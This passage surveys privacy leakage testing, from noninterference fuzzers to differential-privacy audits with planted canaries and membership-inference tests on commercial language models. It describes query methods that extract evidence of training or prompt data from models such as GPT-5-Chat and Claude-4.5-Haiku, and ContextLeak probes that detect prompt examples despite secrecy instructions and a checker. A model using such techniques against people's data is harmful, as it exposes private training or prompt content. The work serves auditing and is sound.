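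Only Pasqua and colleagues tested a labelled set of safe programs. They say their tools give no false alarms "by construction", because each reported leak is based on two actual runs with the same public input and different public outputs. They compared the tools with Phosphor, which tracks secret data through a single run and raises an alarm if it reaches a public output. Phosphor found nine of the 14 leaks and wrongly flagged one safe program, which discarded the secret part of the data before the output. A paired test avoids that mistake because the output stays the same when the secret changes. However, the guarantee of no false alarms holds only if the program is deterministic.

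Blackwell et al. and Gruner et al. tested only programs with known leaks, so their results give no false-alarm rate and only limited evidence of how well the tools would find unknown leaks. Gruner et al. chose each secret, and how to alter it, with the known flaw in mind. They estimate that preparing a program takes about five to eight hours, including identifying the secrets.

Test setup can matter more than the choice of fuzzer. FlowFuzz found Heartbleed in an average of 33 milliseconds, while LeakFuzzer took about 11 hours and missed it in a quarter of its 24-hour runs. In the FlowFuzz test, Gruner and colleagues started from a valid example and fed requests directly to the relevant part of OpenSSL, which probably explains much of the difference.

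LeakFuzzer had the most trouble with a network driver of only 439 lines, because very few inputs trigger the driver's leak. It found the leak in eight of 20 runs, although 19 of the runs reached the same number of branches. Both LeakFuzzer and FlowFuzz did much better than the standard checkers they were compared with. A checker for illegal memory accesses found only one of FlowFuzz's ten leaks, and two other checkers together found three of LeakFuzzer's ten.

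### How many bits leak

A password checker has to leak something, because nobody could log in if it gave the same reply to right and wrong passwords. Each "wrong password" reply lets an attacker rule out one guess, so every working checker will fail a strict noninterference test. For this reason, Blackwell and colleagues listed measuring the size of leaks as future work.

*NIFuzz* (2025) describes a fuzzer that estimates leakage in bits. One of its measures is the number of different outputs a program gives for the same public input as the secret varies. If that number is k, one run can reveal at most log₂ k bits about the secret. A fuzzer can count only the outputs it triggers, so its count may be too low.

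Another measure, conditional mutual information, takes into account how likely each output is. With S for the secret, O for the output and P for the public input, it is

$$I(S; O \mid P) = H(O \mid P) - H(O \mid P, S),$$

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain the output is to someone who knows only the public input. The second is how uncertain it remains to someone who also knows the secret. In a program without randomness, the public input and the secret together determine the output, so the second term is zero and the leak equals the first term. The derivation in *NIFuzz* relies on this.

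Suppose a checker protects a four-digit PIN, and all 10,000 PINs are equally likely. The table compares a sound checker with two faulty ones.

| The checker's reply to one guess | Different replies | Largest possible leak | Average leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the guess is right | 2 | 1 bit | 0.0015 bits |
| How many digits are right before the first wrong one | 5 | 2.3 bits | 0.52 bits |
| The PIN itself | 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 13.3 bits |

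A yes-or-no test for leaks would fail all three, although the first is harmless if the checker limits the number of guesses. The second lets an attacker work out the PIN one digit at a time, in at most 40 guesses. The average differs between these two by a factor of about 350, compared with only 2.3 for the maximum. But the average assumes that all PINs are equally likely, and real users favour some over others.

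The researchers tested NIFuzz on 14 programs and compared its estimates with the true size of each leak. At least one run on Heartbleed gave an estimate of zero, which means the fuzzer had not triggered the leak. They did not search for unknown leaks in this experiment.

Measuring a leak also doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. Someone has to set a limit, but Blackwell observes in an essay on this work that most programs have no written security policy. The tester often has to write the leakage contract before testing.

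### What the tools take for granted

In all these experiments, the secret was a password, a key, a file or a region of memory, and the tester could quickly replace it without changing the rest of the program.

Rerunning the program also took little computing. On its hardest leak, FlowFuzz needed an average of 13.8 million pairs of runs, which it completed in about four and a half hours. A search on that scale would be infeasible if each new secret required hours of computing before the program could run.

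The tools also rely on the same input giving the same output, and their designers took steps to ensure this. FlowFuzz resets the clock and the source of random numbers between runs. He et al. replaced the memory allocator because it could give the two copies different addresses. An outsider usually can't make such changes to a system running on someone else's computers.

The simple measures fail when outputs aren't repeatable. If a program gives 1,000 different replies to one input while the secret stays fixed, counting replies would suggest a leak of up to 10 bits, though none of the variation comes from the secret. The tester must also estimate the second term of the formula by running the program many times with each secret. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) lists methods for this, including black-box estimators that calculate leakage from repeated runs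 with a stated level of confidence. Each measures one fixed quantity for one secret and one kind of observation, so the tester must still decide in advance which feature of the output to measure.

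## Training experiments with planted records and paired models

A developer who controls training can run a true relational test on paired models. Because training is partly random, the result from a single pair is inconclusive, so privacy auditors train many models or plant many records in one model's training data.

### The many-run audit

The auditor chooses a dataset and one extra record, then trains, say, 1,000 models on the dataset alone and 1,000 on the dataset plus the record. The auditor applies a membership test to each model. In the simplest test, the auditor guesses that a model was trained on the record if its loss on the record (a measure of how badly it predicts the record) is below a threshold.

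Differential privacy limits how far the test's true positive rate (TPR) can exceed its false positive rate (FPR). Rearranging that limit gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln \frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

A provider's mathematical proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an audit gives a lower limit. If the audit's lower limit is above the proof's upper limit, the proof or the code is wrong, unless the audit's result is due to sampling error.

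Suppose the test flags 300 of the 1,000 models that saw the record and 50 of the 1,000 that did not. If δ is negligible, the formula gives ln(0.30/0.05), or about 1.8, compared with a declared ε of 1. Both rates are estimates, so auditors usually correct for sampling error with Clopper-Pearson intervals, which give the range of true rates compatible with a count. At 95% confidence for both rates together, the true positive rate could be as low as 27.2% and the false positive rate as high as 6.5%. The lower limit on ε is then about 1.4, which refutes the declared value. With the same percentages from only 100 models on each side, the lower limit would be about 0.6, which is too low to refute it.

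The number of models also limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can prove. With 1,000 models per side, even a test that made no mistakes would show only that ε is at least 5.6. Contradicting a declared ε of 8 would take about 11,000 models per side.

A many-run audit comes as close as desired to the true ε with the right dataset, record and test, and enough runs. But Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) write in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that a meaningful result takes hundreds or thousands of training runs, which may not be practical.

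### A guarantee that failed its audit

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) used a many-run audit to refute the published privacy guarantee of Backpropagation Clipping, a training method with open-source code. The method had trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy at a declared ε of 0.21 and δ of 10⁻⁵, a 30-fold improvement on the previous state of the art.

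The auditors first needed a record that the model would noticeably memorize. They took 25 digit images, gave them wrong labels, and trained 1,000 models with each. They kept the image that gave the highest limit on ε and added a checkerboard pattern in one corner to make it stand out. They used another 2,000 models to choose the loss threshold. Then they discarded all these models and started again with new ones, to guard against lucky choices. Ding and colleagues built the same precaution into their tool.

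For the audit itself, they trained 100,000 models with the image and 100,000 without it. The test flagged 4,922 of the models that had seen the image and 174 of those that had not. With confidence limits wide enough to keep the chance of error below one in ten billion, the true positive rate was at least 4.491% and the false positive rate at most 0.274%. These bounds put ε above 2.79, more than ten times the declared value.

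The test missed 95% of the models that had seen the image and was right only 52.4% of the time overall. A system that really met an ε of 0.21 could allow an accuracy of up to 55.2%, so an auditor who measured only overall accuracy would have found nothing wrong. The test revealed the violation because it gave so few false alarms.

The cause was a mistake in how the code scaled its noise. Like VaultGemma's training, the method caps each example's influence and adds random noise in proportion to the cap. The code averaged the error over a batch of 4,096 images, which divided each image's influence by 4,096 before the cap applied. It then divided the noise by 4,096 as well, which would have been correct only if the averaging had come after the cap, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began to correct the code, but the model was much less accurate with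 the right amount of noise.

Tramèr and colleagues treated the training code as a black box that takes in a dataset and returns a model. They had to read the code to find the fault, which is consistent with Cebere and colleagues' warning that a black-box test does not locate the error.

The whole exercise took over 250,000 models and 50 hours on eight graphics processors. About 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence. Training even 1,000 was practical only because one processor could train two of these tiny models a minute.

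### Many coin flips in one training run

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses many canaries in one training run instead of training many models. The auditor flips a fair coin for each canary and puts it in the training data only if the coin comes up heads. After training, the auditor gives every canary a score, such as how much its loss fell during training. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and can decline to guess about the rest.

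Before training, the odds on each coin are even. If the training procedure satisfies differential privacy with δ at zero, seeing the model can shift those odds by a factor of at most e^ε. Each guess is therefore right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73.1% when ε is 1. Steinke and colleagues prove that the canaries can share a training run without invalidating this limit. If the auditor makes r guesses, then for any number v,

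$$\Pr[\text{at least } v \text{ correct}] \le \Pr\left[\text{Binomial}\left(r, \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right) \ge v\right],$$

where the right-hand side is the chance of at least v heads in r flips of a coin biased to that degree. The auditor reports the largest ε that the observed count rules out. For example, 800 correct guesses out of 1,000 show with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.25.

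One experiment used a model that classifies small photographs, with 5,000 canaries and a training set of 50,000 images. With a declared ε of 4, the audit gave a lower limit of 1.8 on ε. With a declared ε of 8, it gave 3.5, and the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

These results required far more access than an outsider would have. The auditor saw the model's weights after every training step and could plant artificial updates in place of images, each affecting a single weight. Steinke and colleagues also varied the number of guesses and reported the best result, so their true confidence was somewhat below the stated 95%.

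The limits were weaker when the auditor could plant only images and see only the finished model. More canaries did not always help, perhaps because the model lacked the capacity to memorise them all. Adding ordinary training data weakened the audit considerably. Steinke and colleagues could not say whether a finished model leaks less than the formal analysis allows or whether their membership test was too weak to detect the leakage. Either explanation is discouraging for an audit of a large language model, where canaries would be a tiny share of the training data.

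### What one run can miss

One-run audits can underestimate ε even under ideal conditions. Steinke and colleagues simulated a system that releases a noisy version of each of 100,000 coin flips, where the true ε was 4.38. Their best lower limit on ε was 2.675, which came from guessing only the 1,510 clearest cases and getting 1,439 right. More guesses would have reduced the sampling error but included harder cases.

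Keinan and colleagues explain why such gaps arise, using three programs that offer no differential privacy. One publishes a single record chosen at random. This completely exposes that record, but an auditor who has to guess about many records learns nothing about the others. Another program usually publishes nothing but occasionally publishes the entire dataset, so a single run will probably look harmless.

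The last program takes a list of secret bits and reveals only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Anyone who knows all the bits but one can work out the missing bit. Differential privacy is meant to protect against such a person. But a one-run auditor can only guess, because a coin flip decided each bit and the auditor doesn't know the others. Keinan and colleagues call this interference and consider it the main obstacle to auditing the standard method of private training, which adds up the influence of many examples at every step.

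Their experiments suggest two ways to reduce the problem. They audited a simulated training procedure with 1,000 weights and a declared ε of 2. The average lower limit was 0.49 with one canary per weight and 0.62 with eight, since the extra guesses outweighed the extra interference. They also designed an adaptive audit, in which the auditor learns the true answer after each guess and uses it for the next. In a simpler simulation, this audit gave higher limits than the ordinary one-run audit, and the limits kept rising as the number of canaries grew.

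Others have changed the guessing game or the canaries. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a 2024 version of the game in which the auditor sorts canaries into groups, trains on one from each, and guesses which one was used. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that this version consistently gives higher limits than the original. It also introduces a method for optimising the canary images to be as detectable as possible. This helped when the declared ε was large, but less consistently when it was 1, probably because the added noise masked the traces of memorisation.

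The strongest membership tests train additional models for comparison, to correct for records that are easy to predict anyway. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) rules these tests out for one-run auditing because they need extra training runs. An auditor of a fine-tuned language model can instead use the original model for comparison, since it has already been trained.

### Comparing a model before and after an update

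In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Rühle, Köpf and colleagues (2019) compared snapshots of language models from before and after an update. They proposed two measures, differential score and differential rank, and found that the comparison could reveal detailed information about how the training data had changed.

Snapshots of a model from before and after an update form a natural pair, but an auditor would prefer a closer match. The two snapshots differ in all the data that the update added or removed, and in the extra training. If a sentence becomes more probable after the update, the model may have been trained on that sentence or only on many similar ones. Planting a random subset of the canaries solves this problem because the canaries left out show how much the update raised the probability of similar text.

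### Canaries that a language model will remember

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) combined the two ideas in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. They fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on about 466,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which the US government had made public during an investigation. They planted 3,000 canaries in the training data and held out another 3,000 of the same kind. Each canary's score was its log probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log probability under the original model.

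A canary should be unusual enough to leave a trace, but not so strange that the model cannot learn it. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025), Panda and colleagues built canaries from pairs of tokens that never occur next to each other in the training data. Mitchell and colleagues object that such text would not occur in real user data. They instead had Gemma write emails that might have circulated inside an energy company around 2000. They generated these emails at various temperatures, where a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common in the output. At 0.8, the canaries read like ordinary office emails about pipelines and freight trains, while at 3 they are fragments of many languages.

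With this method, the auditor needs to know only the general format of the private data. The auditor can also read the canaries freely and repeat them to see how leakage grows with the number of copies, without putting anyone's real emails at greater risk.

The best temperature depended on how much the model could learn. Mitchell and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest unchanged. In a smaller Gemma model with very few additional weights, canaries at temperatures of 0.8 and 1 were the most detectable. With more weights, the best temperature rose to 1.5 and then 2. Completely random tokens worked well only when the researchers trained all the model's weights. An auditor who plants random strings in a model fine-tuned with LoRA could therefore detect little leakage from them even though more natural text leaks badly.

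They measured leakage with a number μ, defined as

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It compares the auditor's task to telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. When μ is 0, the curves coincide and the test is useless. When it is 1.35, a test can catch 75% of members while wrongly flagging 25% of non-members. They took the highest value over many thresholds, so even a model with no leak would usually score a little above zero. With 3,000 canaries on each side, perfect detection gives 7.17.

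With ten copies of each canary planted in the training data, the highest-temperature canaries could be identified perfectly from the fine-tuned model's probabilities. The copies replaced 6.4% of the training data, a larger share than a company would probably accept in a product. This model had no formal privacy guarantee, so the result measured its leakage but did not refute any claim.

The choice of canary also mattered for models trained with a little protective noise. In one experiment with the smaller model and a single copy of each canary, the formal guarantee was a μ of about 13,000, or 572 under more realistic assumptions. Both values are high enough to allow perfect detection, so the guarantee offered no protection. Yet only the invented emails gave a measured μ above 1.35, the threshold for concern used by Mitchell and colleagues. An auditor using any of the older kinds of canary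 would have seen no sign that the noise was insufficient.

### When the auditor sees only text

Companies sometimes fine-tune a model on private data, have it write artificial examples, and release only those. Mitchell and colleagues tested whether an auditor could tell from the artificial text which canaries were in the private data. They had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails in response to one generic request, and gave the auditor the emails but not the model.

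An older method counts how often each token follows another in the released text, then uses the counts to estimate the probability of each canary. Mitchell and colleagues instead fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma on the released emails and tested that copy for the original canaries. Planting a canary may slightly change the model's word choice across thousands of emails, even if no single email resembles the canary. Training a second model on all the emails adds up these small changes.

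The table shows the share of planted canaries each method caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of the unplanted ones. Random guessing would catch about 1%.

| Canary | Copies of each | Caught by counting token pairs | Caught by training a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented email, temperature 2 | 10 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Invented email, temperature 0.8 | 10 | 1.2% | 17.2% |
| Real Enron email | 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
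| Random tokens | 10 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Invented email, temperature 2 | 3 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Invented email, temperature 0.8 | 3 | 1.1% | 2.8% |

With ten copies, the best estimate of μ was 7.17, the maximum, when the auditor could read the model's probabilities, and about 2.5 from text alone. The text-only leak is still serious, but it depended heavily on repetition. With three copies, the highest μ for any kind of canary was 0.7. The result for real emails is perhaps the most worrying, because nobody had designed them to be memorable.

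The paper's pseudocode lists the planted canaries among the inputs for training the second model, which would make the audit worthless if the model had trained on them. But the written description mentions only the artificial emails, and the results support it, since training directly on the canaries would probably have made them easy to detect even when the first model had seen only three copies. Mitchell and colleagues also report the highest μ reached at any point in the second model's training, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would with a stopping point fixed in advance.

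Working from text also took a lot of computing. By their figures, writing the emails and training the second model took about seven times as much computing as the original fine-tuning, while reading the canaries' probabilities directly took less than a twentieth as much as the fine-tuning. They did not test how the result would change with fewer emails, which matters to anyone who has to pay for each reply.

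### Secrets placed in the prompt

Developers can also adapt a model by putting examples in its prompt, without any training. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) audited this practice in *ContextLeak* on models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. Before each run, they flipped a coin to decide whether to replace one of the prompt's 20 private examples with a canary. They then asked the model a question whose answer should depend on whether the canary was there. Changing the secret takes only another query, so these experiments come close to the speed and control of a processor test.

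Panda and colleagues had their best results with canaries that used tokens found nowhere else in the training data, but these are unavailable here because nobody can teach a model a new token through a prompt. Choi and colleagues compared random strings of letters and digits, strings of rare words, and false statements about the world. The random strings were generally the most reliable.

They first tested informal defences, such as instructions to keep the examples secret and a second model that checks each reply for leaked examples. The checker blocked an ordinary attempt to make the model recite its examples. In one classification task, however, the auditor could still detect the canary under every defence, because a difference between replies was enough for detection, even if they contained no secret text. The auditor saw only the final answer in these tests.

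They also tested two defences with formal guarantees. Both divide the examples into small groups and have the model answer once with each group. For classification, the software counts the answers as votes, adds noise to the counts, and returns the answer with the highest resulting count. For longer replies, it converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists, and adds noise. The model also writes a set of replies without seeing the examples, and the software returns the one closest to the noisy average.

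The table compares Choi and colleagues' estimates, across four tasks and three models, with Steinke and colleagues' one-run audit of the image classifier.

| Declared ε | One-run audit of an image model | ContextLeak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.54 to 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.91 to 1.23 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.41 to 1.72 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 1.95 to 2.16 |

None of these figures contradicts a declared guarantee. The two columns are not equally strong evidence, because Choi and colleagues give single estimates without confidence limits. Most of their experiments used 100 runs. If half of those runs contained the canary, rates of 74% and 10% would give an estimate of 2.0, but the lower limit at 95% confidence would be only about 1.0.

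For the formal defences, Choi and colleagues also showed the auditor the noisy vote counts or the noisy average, before the software turned them into a reply. A user sees only the winning label or the chosen text, which can stay the same when the counts change, so the figures don't show how much someone could learn from the reply alone.

Even without noise, the estimates reached only 2.18 to 2.81, although the formal analysis sets no limit on leakage in that case. Choi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the division into groups, since the canary can influence only one vote in ten. Their estimation method probably also contributed. They fixed the false positive rate at 10%, so an estimate above 2.2 requires the auditor to catch more than 90% of the canaries.

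A weak result can also mean the audit failed. With a small Llama model and no noise, the auditor was right 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing. Choi and colleagues think the small model could not follow the auditor's instructions well enough to reveal what was in its prompt. A differently worded question might still have exposed the canary.

*SnapAudit* (2025), another audit of examples in prompts, does include confidence limits, but it converts the error rates into μ and then into ε, which can change the result a great deal. In the worked example with 1,000 models on each side, the direct formula gave a lower limit on ε of about 1.4. The same confidence limits correspond to a μ of about 0.9, which converts to an ε of about 3.9 when δ is 10⁻⁵. The higher figure is justified only if the leak has the bell-curve form that μ assumes, as it roughly does when the protection comes from bell-shaped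 noise. Without that assumption, the observed error rates are compatible with a declared ε of 2.

### Auditing after the coins have landed

In all these audits, somebody randomly chose which records to include before the model was trained. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes a way to audit a model after its release, using one set of records known to be in the training data and another known not to be. The paper compares earlier audits to randomised drug trials and its own to an observational study, in which researchers don't choose who takes the drug.

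The two sets may differ in ways unrelated to training. If the members are mostly news articles and the non-members mostly private letters, a test could separate them by style even if the model had memorised nothing. The paper therefore adjusts its estimate of leakage for such differences. The auditor no longer needs to control training, but needs reliable information about what was in the data.

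## Membership tests on deployed models from text alone

An outsider who tests a commercial model usually has no list of its training data and, unlike the developer, cannot plant canaries and retrain the model. The outsider can only look in the model's replies for signs that a particular passage was in the training data.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) began this line of research with *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They used Google's and Amazon's machine-learning services to build classifiers, which sort records into categories. They could send a classifier a record and read its prediction, but couldn't look inside it. They trained a second model to distinguish a classifier's predictions on its training records from its predictions on new ones, and showed that such classifiers can reveal whether a record was in their training data. One of their datasets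 contained hospital discharge records. They could check every answer because they had supplied the data, which people who test commercial chatbots mostly can't do.

### Asking the model to finish a passage

A model that trained on a passage may complete it more faithfully than one that did not. *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) turned this idea into an early test that needs only generated text. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, developed it further. Their tester gives the model the opening of a passage, asks for the rest many times, and compares each continuation with the real ending. One of their measures is

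$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{words of the real ending inside a matching run of at least } L \text{ words}}{\text{all words of the real ending}}.$$

Suppose the real ending has 40 words, and a continuation reproduces ten of them in a row and another two consecutive words elsewhere. If L is 3, the two words don't count and the coverage is 25%. The tester can take the average or the highest coverage over all the continuations. Hallinan and colleagues find the highest value appealing because a model is unlikely to reproduce a passage closely by chance.

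Hallinan and colleagues report results as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 50%. On short Wikipedia passages, the coverage test reached 62% to 64% for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while an older text-only test, in which the model picks the original from a set of paraphrases, reached about 55%. Sampling more continuations tended to help. GPT-4o was harder to test, which they interpret as a sign of better privacy protection. But newer chat models may just be less likely to continue a text word for word, in which case this kind of test would miss other kinds of leaks.

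### Estimating probabilities one word at a time

In a long continuation, once the model chooses a different word from the original, everything after it depends on that choice and may have little to do with the real passage. SimMIA, the test in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, therefore samples only the next word, then supplies the correct one and repeats. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, from September 2026, uses the same kind of sampling to estimate the log-likelihood score that a tester could compute directly if the company supplied probabilities.

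For each position in the passage, the tester sends all the words before it and collects several suggestions for the next word. With few samples, the right word may never appear, so the test gives partial credit for words of similar meaning. Each suggestion counts as

$$K = \exp\left(\frac{\cos - 1}{\tau}\right),$$

where cos is a standard measure of how close two words are in meaning, equal to 1 for identical words, and τ sets how quickly the credit falls. With the value used for commercial models, τ = 0.1, the exact word counts as 1, a word with a similarity of 0.8 counts as 0.14, and one with 0.5 counts as 0.007. The average over all suggestions estimates the word's probability, and averaging the logarithms over the passage gives an estimated log-likelihood, LL.

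This estimate is a weak signal by itself. On 32-word Wikipedia passages and an open model, Pythia-6.9B, it gave an AUC of only 58.8%. The tester therefore repeats the procedure with other text in front of the passage, first seven examples of non-members and then seven examples of members. The final score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{LL_{\text{non-members in front}} - LL_{\text{members in front}}}{LL_{\text{nothing in front}}}.$$

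Non-member examples tend to lower a member passage's probability more than a non-member passage's. For instance, if the three estimates are −2.3, −1.9 and −2.0, the score is 0.2, while −2.1, −2.0 and −2.0 give 0.05, which is weaker evidence of membership. With the non-member examples, the AUC on Pythia-6.9B rose to 84.8%.

### How the researchers knew what was in the data

The researchers then tested the method on three commercial models from 2025, using 120 presumed members and 120 presumed non-members, each 32 words long. On average, it identified 42.0% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members.

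| Model | Members caught at 5% false positives | AUC | Cost of the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 67.3% | 91.0% | $267 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.5% | 78.2% | $78 |
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 22.1% | 66.3% | $241 |

Testing each passage took about 1,000 requests, with ten samples per word and three versions of the preceding text. This is practical for a few hundred short passages but not for searching millions of candidates.

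The researchers did not have the companies' training data, so they inferred membership from dates. The passages come from WikiMIA-25, a collection that *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* introduced. It labels Wikipedia text about events added in 2015 and 2016 as members, because companies very probably trained on Wikipedia. It labels text about events added between March and September 2025 as non-members, because that text should be too recent. Both assumptions are reasonable, but neither is confirmed by a record of what the companies used.

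The sample is also small. A false-positive rate of 5% on 120 non-members is six errors, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. The researchers also set the threshold on the same passages they used to measure the result, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

Results on the same collection have also varied widely. The paper that introduced SimMIA reported that the method caught 51.3% of members on Claude-4.5-Haiku at a 5% false-positive rate. The paper on the word-level test reported 6.2% from its own run of SimMIA on that model. The two evaluations may have used different passages or examples from the collection, or Anthropic may have changed the model or the software around it. An auditor could not rely on either number for a new set of passages.

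### Good scores without a model

The labels cause a deeper problem, because the date that defines a member is often visible in the text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from WikiMIA, an older collection built in the same way as WikiMIA-25. One member passage describes a hurricane that threatened Hawaii in 2014, and one non-member passage describes the Chinese balloon that crossed North America in early 2023. Anyone can sort these two correctly from the years, without querying a model.

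Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how well "blind" tests, which look only at the text, identify members. The simplest one for WikiMIA flags a passage as a member if all the dates in it fall before 2023. It caught 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, while the best published test that queried a model caught 43.2%. A classifier that used only which words occur in a passage caught 94.7%.

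They found the same weakness in all eight collections they examined. The table shows five of them.

| Collection | What gave members away | Blind test | Best published test with a model | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Words in the passage | 94.7% | 43.2% | 5% |
| Scientific preprints, all earlier papers against one later month | Only old papers in the citations | 10.6% | 5.9% | 1% |
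| Scientific preprints, one month against the next | Rare words | 2.7% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Mostly formatting of the preface | 55.1% | 18.8% | 1% |
| Image captions (LAION-MI) | Short character sequences | 8.9% | 2.5% | 1% |

Researchers had tried to remove the problem when they built several of these collections. For the books, they had matched the years of first publication, but Project Gutenberg had changed the format of its web links between the two batches. When Das and colleagues used only the text of the books, they still identified 16.6% of members. For the captions, the non-members had gone through translation software that never produced certain characters. Even preprints from adjacent months differed. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a tag used for one conference's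 final papers.

The word classifier had an advantage over ordinary membership tests, because Das and colleagues trained it on some of the labelled members and non-members before trying it on the rest. The date rule had no such training and still beat the published tests. The comparison shows that the published tests' scores aren't enough to tell whether they detected real leakage or only dates and formatting.

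A test that queries a model can indirectly detect a passage's date. A model trained in 2024 has probably processed thousands of pages about the events of 2015, so it will predict a passage about them better than one about the events of 2025. It would do so even if the developer had removed the 2015 passage from the training data.

The example passages in the word-level test may strengthen this effect. In both Wikipedia collections, the non-member examples are recent and the member examples are old. Putting recent news before an old passage could lower the probability the model assigns to the passage simply because the period changes. On Pythia-6.9B, swapping three of the seven examples in each group reduced the AUC from 84.8% to 48.7%, no better than guessing. Correctly labelled examples from code repositories gave only 56.5%. The researchers conclude that the test needs correctly labelled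 examples of the same kind of text, but a test that detected only the period would fail in the same way.

Dates can't explain every good result. SimMIA averaged an AUC of 70.3% with Pythia-6.9B on MIMIR, a collection based on the Pile, which is a public dataset used to train the Pythia models. But its results ranged from 53.8% on Hacker News posts to 91.3% on mathematics problems, so success on one kind of text is weak evidence of success on another. No comparable check exists for the three commercial models.

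Hallinan and colleagues acknowledged the date problem in their Wikipedia collections and built a harder collection. It pairs the 2016 version of an article's summary with a version from 2024 or later, so both cover the same topic and have similar lengths. This removes the largest difference, but the newer version may still mention newer events, and the older version's label depends on an assumption about what the companies collected.

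### The missing comparison

Zhang and colleagues argue that better collections will not solve the problem. They consider a writer who wants to prove to a judge that a company trained on a certain text. The writer has to show that the test would rarely accuse an innocent company. For a text x, the false positive rate that matters is

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr[\text{the test flags } x \mid \text{the model trained without } x],$$

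where the probability covers all the models that the company might have produced from the same data without x. Estimating it would require training such models. The writer doesn't know the rest of the data or the training method, and could not afford to repeat the training anyway.

The usual substitute is to run the test on other texts that the model cannot have trained on and count the false alarms. This measures a different quantity because it varies the text and keeps the model fixed. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case in which half of all models predict a text well without training on it, while no model predicts any of the comparison texts well. The estimated false positive rate would be zero, but the true rate for this text would be 50%.

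The error matters because the strength of the evidence depends on how often the test flags both members and non-members. If it flags 42% of members and 5% of non-members, a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 8.4. If it actually flags 30% of non-members from the same period as the writer's texts, the factor is only 1.4.

Some researchers try to make the comparison texts as similar as possible by taking members from just before a model's cutoff date and non-members from just after it. Zhang and colleagues point out that this does not test older texts, which a model is most likely to have memorised. The company may also have collected a newspaper's articles a year before the official cutoff. The test would then find nothing, even if the company had used all the earlier articles, because none from the final month were in the data. Official cutoff dates are also not always reliable.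 OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some later material.

Another suggestion is to compare a published article with its unpublished drafts. A final version usually differs in quality from a draft, which could make it more predictable to any model. Publication also affects what other web pages say. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia, but on none of the books, would still assign the published text a higher probability than a copy with the other name, because so many pages discuss Harry Potter. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book is poor evidence that it was trained on the book itself.

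A test's error rate in the laboratory applies only to the models and texts used there, so good laboratory results don't answer the objection. Zhang and colleagues conclude that membership tests on ordinary text cannot soundly prove that a commercial model was trained on that text, however good the tests become. The objection is strongest when a serious accusation rests on one text. A regulator deciding only which models to examine more closely could accept weaker evidence, but a test that mainly detects when a text was written would be little use even for that.

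### Marks planted before publication

The writer can avoid the problem by creating the comparison in advance. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article before publishing it, and keeps the other possible numbers as unused alternatives. Later, a tester computes how well the model predicts each number and ranks them all. If the company did not train on the article, the published number has no reason to rank higher than any other. The tester declares membership if it is among the top k of the set X of candidates. Zhang and colleagues prove that

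$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|X|}.$$

For any model, at most k candidates can rank in the top k. If the published number was chosen at random and the choice had no influence on the model, the number therefore ranks in the top k with probability at most k/|X|. With 1,000 candidates, a test that requires a top-ten rank has a false positive rate of at most 1%.

This is a relational test that an outsider can run. The tester has only one model, but the random choice before publication takes the place of a second, much as random assignment did in Tschantz and colleagues' advertising experiment. The model's general skill at predicting numbers doesn't matter, because it affects all candidates alike.

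The guarantee holds only if the choice is truly random and the mark does not influence other pages that the company might collect. A catchy invented name would fail the second condition if readers repeated it. Zhang and colleagues suggest putting a meaningless string in the page's code, where crawlers collect it but readers don't see it. Other researchers have proposed similar "copyright traps", but without a way to limit false positives.

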